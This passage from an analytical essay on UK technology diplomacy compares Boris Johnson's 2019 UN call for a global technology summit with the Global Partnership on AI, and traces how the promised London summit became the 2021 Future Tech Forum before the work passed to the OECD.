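| | Johnson's call | GPAI at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging technology in general | AI |
| Membership | An invitation to all UN members | Fifteen founders committed to democratic values |
| Method | New global principles, and more influence in standards bodies | Research and practical projects based on the OECD AI Principles |
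| Host | The UK government, for a summit in London | A secretariat at the OECD in Paris, with expert centres in Paris and Montréal |

The most important difference is in method. Johnson's first priority was agreement on principles, whereas GPAI's founders started from existing ones. American negotiators had also made sure that GPAI would not set standards or make policy. A government that wanted new global rules for technology could have used GPAI's research as evidence, but would have had to negotiate the rules elsewhere.

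The UK did follow up Johnson's request on standards bodies, but through the G7. In April 2021, with Britain in the chair, the group's digital ministers endorsed a framework for working together on digital technical standards. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2021), they said they wanted such standards to support their "core values" and opposed government attempts to impose a different system. This was close to what Johnson had asked for, and GPAI had no part in it.

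GPAI came closer to meeting Johnson's requests about design and transparency. Its founders wanted AI to respect human rights, and its working group on responsible AI later set up a project on the transparency of social media platforms. The British-funded research on data justice addressed another of his worries, that people had no say in how others used their data. But Johnson had wanted governments to "insist" on transparency, and GPAI's experts could only recommend it.

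### The promised London summit

In 2018, before Johnson became prime minister, the House of Lords committee on AI recommended that the government hold a summit in London by the end of 2019 to develop a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. Governments, industry, academics and civil society would take part as equally as possible. Theresa May's government neither accepted nor rejected the idea. It replied to this part of the report, in *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), by describing its new AI institutions and a package of up to £0.95 billion for the industry.

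Like the committee, Johnson proposed bringing a mix of governments to London to seek a common set of principles, but his proposal covered all new technology rather than AI alone. It is not known whether he or his advisers had the Lords' report in mind.

Three weeks after the speech, an MP asked the Cabinet Office what it had planned for the summit and how it would make sure the summit took account of public opinion. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 21 October in a written answer titled *Technology* (Dowden, 2019). He said that planning was "ongoing" and that the government would seek participants from universities, industry and civil society and would announce more "in due course". He did not say whether it would consult the public, but his answer does show that a department was following up on the invitation made in the speech.

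The summit did not take place in 2020. The pandemic is the likeliest reason, though no announcement of a postponement has turned up.

On 30 January 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee wrote to the government to follow up the 2018 report. Among other things, it asked whether ministers had any plans for a global summit in London to develop a common framework for ethical AI, as the Lords had proposed, and whether they would sign up to an international set of principles. The science minister, Amanda Solloway, answered on 14 August.

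Solloway (2020) responded on the summit by writing that the government was working with the technology community on London Tech Week, which the pandemic had delayed from spring to September. London Tech Week is an annual programme of conferences and other events, open to anyone, where governments do not negotiate principles. Solloway did not mention Johnson's invitation, although the committee had come close to describing it. She cited the OECD recommendation on principles and a similar non-binding set from the G20, the group of large economies.

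The omission may have innocent explanations. Solloway worked in the business department, while the Cabinet Office had been planning the summit, and the committee had asked only about AI. The government may also have been unwilling to promise an international gathering during a pandemic. But Solloway thanked the committee for its patience while the government sought input from teams "across Government", so the letter should have reflected more than one department's knowledge.

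If ministers saw GPAI as their answer to Johnson's call, her silence about it is harder to explain. The committee had asked about international work on ethical AI, which gave her an obvious opportunity to say that the government regarded GPAI as a substitute for the summit.

### Baroness Barran's link to the speech

Less than four weeks later, on 9 September 2020, the minister Baroness Barran did connect GPAI with Johnson, telling the Lords that "further to the Prime Minister's statement on this last year", the UK had committed to global leadership as a founding member of the partnership.

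She did not say which statement she meant, but it was almost certainly Johnson's UN speech. Hansard shows that the Bishop of Oxford had just reminded her that "a year ago" the prime minister had set out a vision "in his speech to the United Nations". The bishop summarised that vision as the UK becoming a global leader in ethical and responsible technologies, which is almost exactly how Johnson had described the country near the end of the speech. Nobody in the exchange had mentioned any other statement by the prime minister.

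Barran's use of "further to" is less clear. The phrase can mean that one thing led to another, or only that the second came later and concerned the same subject. The bishop had raised the speech, and he had asked her to affirm the importance of ethics, not to report what had happened to Johnson's proposals.

The UK had expressed interest in the project before Johnson took office, so the dates do not fit the claim that it joined GPAI because of his speech. The speech may still have given British officials another reason to persist when the US was refusing to take part in the winter of 2019–20, since their prime minister had publicly called for countries to co-operate on technology. But no document from those months shows that it had this effect.

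Other officials did not describe GPAI in this way. That October, the House of Lords Liaison Committee asked Lorna Gratton of the Office for AI about GPAI and ethics. She did not mention the UN speech, although the Bishop of Oxford had asked the previous question. No later ministerial statement repeating Barran's link has been found.

### The Future Tech Forum

In 2021, when it held the G7 presidency, the UK revived the London summit as the Future Tech Forum. Dowden, who had answered for the summit in 2019, was now digital secretary and chaired the April meeting of G7 ministers that welcomed the plan. The ministers wrote of the need for a "broad coalition", echoing Johnson's phrase, but the invitation, which he had opened to the UN's members, was now limited to "like-minded democratic partners".

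The government's description of its aims still resembled the speech in some ways. In a text for an OECD (2021) conference on blockchain, it presented the forum as part of Britain's "Regulatory Diplomacy", which meant bringing governments, standards bodies and industry together to shape the standards and values of the future global economy. It also wanted to keep national rules on new technology from diverging too much. The G7 had expected the forum in September, but it took place on 29 and 30 November at the Science Museum in London.

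According to the UK Government's chair's statement, *Future Tech Forum* (2021), representatives of more than 20 democratic countries attended. South Korea, Kenya, Finland, Singapore and the US were among them. The UK Government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report*, published the following year, counts 200 participants, some of them online. *The two faces of tech*, a City A.M. article for the opening, lists Google, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Lego, the World Health Organization and the charity Glitch among the organisations taking part. The group was varied, but it included far fewer countries than the UN, which has 193 member states, and China and Russia were plainly not among the "like-minded".

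The programme was almost as broad as Johnson's speech. The first session was on technology and democracy, and its speakers included the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen. Others covered climate change, health, public trust in data and the future of the internet. One was about how nanotechnology, biotechnology and new materials might be used to enhance the human body. AI came up mainly as a tool for tasks such as diagnosing cancer or charging electric cars when green power was cheap.

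The forum did not produce the common principles Johnson had wanted. The chair's statement endorses broad values, including freedom, pluralism and human rights, and records that participants wanted to keep talking. The UK promised to publish a report, look for areas where governments could work together, and explore further meetings. Some of the discussion went against Johnson's approach. The report says participants recognised that international mechanisms and uniform national rules "are not always needed", and that regulators could often manage by sharing information early. It leaves governments with questions, including what their shared principles for future technology are.

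Officials gave two accounts of the forum's origin. In her opening speech, *Future Tech Forum*, the digital secretary, Dorries, said that the prime minister had "announced this summit" at the UN in 2019 and that the UK had assembled "the broadest possible coalition". The chair's report calls the forum "a commitment made under our G7 Presidency" and does not mention the 2019 speech. The G7 (2021) presidency statement, issued on the forum's second day, likewise treats the forum as part of that year's work on digital policy.

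The two accounts are compatible. Johnson made the promise in 2019, and the G7 presidency gave the government an occasion to keep it, a year late and with fewer invitees. Nadine Dorries mentioned both. She was the minister in charge and spoke of "this summit", so her account is much more direct evidence of a link with the UN speech than Barran's remark about GPAI.

The chair's statement had left open the possibility of more meetings, but by the time of the report the government called the forum "a one-off event" and planned to continue the discussion through the OECD. In a 2023 policy paper, the UK Government promised to support the OECD's Global Forum on Technology, which it said built on the London meeting. The OECD set up the Global Forum to hold regular discussions of the long-term opportunities and risks of technology. The OECD, which Johnson had not mentioned in New York, took over the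 work of his summit and, in 2024, GPAI as well.

### Two separate projects

GPAI received little attention at the forum. Neither Dorries's opening speech nor the chair's statement mentions it. The later report covers it in a short box, one of three case studies; the other two are about British regulators and advisers. The box describes GPAI's experts and their projects on climate change, social media and drug discovery, but does not identify the UK as a founder or connect GPAI with anything Johnson had said.

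The clearest sign that governments saw the Future Tech Forum and GPAI as different projects with different sponsors is the communiqué from the G7 summit that Johnson hosted at Carbis Bay, Cornwall, in June 2021. In one paragraph, the G7 leaders welcomed the Future Tech Forum as "the Presidency's initiative", meaning the UK's. A few sentences later, they credited GPAI to the Canadian and French presidencies of 2018 and 2019 and looked forward to its own summit in Paris that November. As chair, the UK could have pressed for a text that presented both as answers to Johnson's 2019 call.

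This explanation also best fits the rest of the evidence. GPAI began before the speech, covered only part of its subject and could not negotiate the principles that Johnson wanted most. It shared some of his aims, so Barran could truthfully mention the two together. For a few months in 2020, when no summit was expected soon, GPAI was useful to a minister who needed something to show for the speech. But it did not replace the summit, which the government held in the same month as GPAI's meeting in Paris.

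Later governments continued to draw on GPAI. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak's government said in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that the AI safety summit planned for that autumn would build on discussions in GPAI, the G7 and the OECD.
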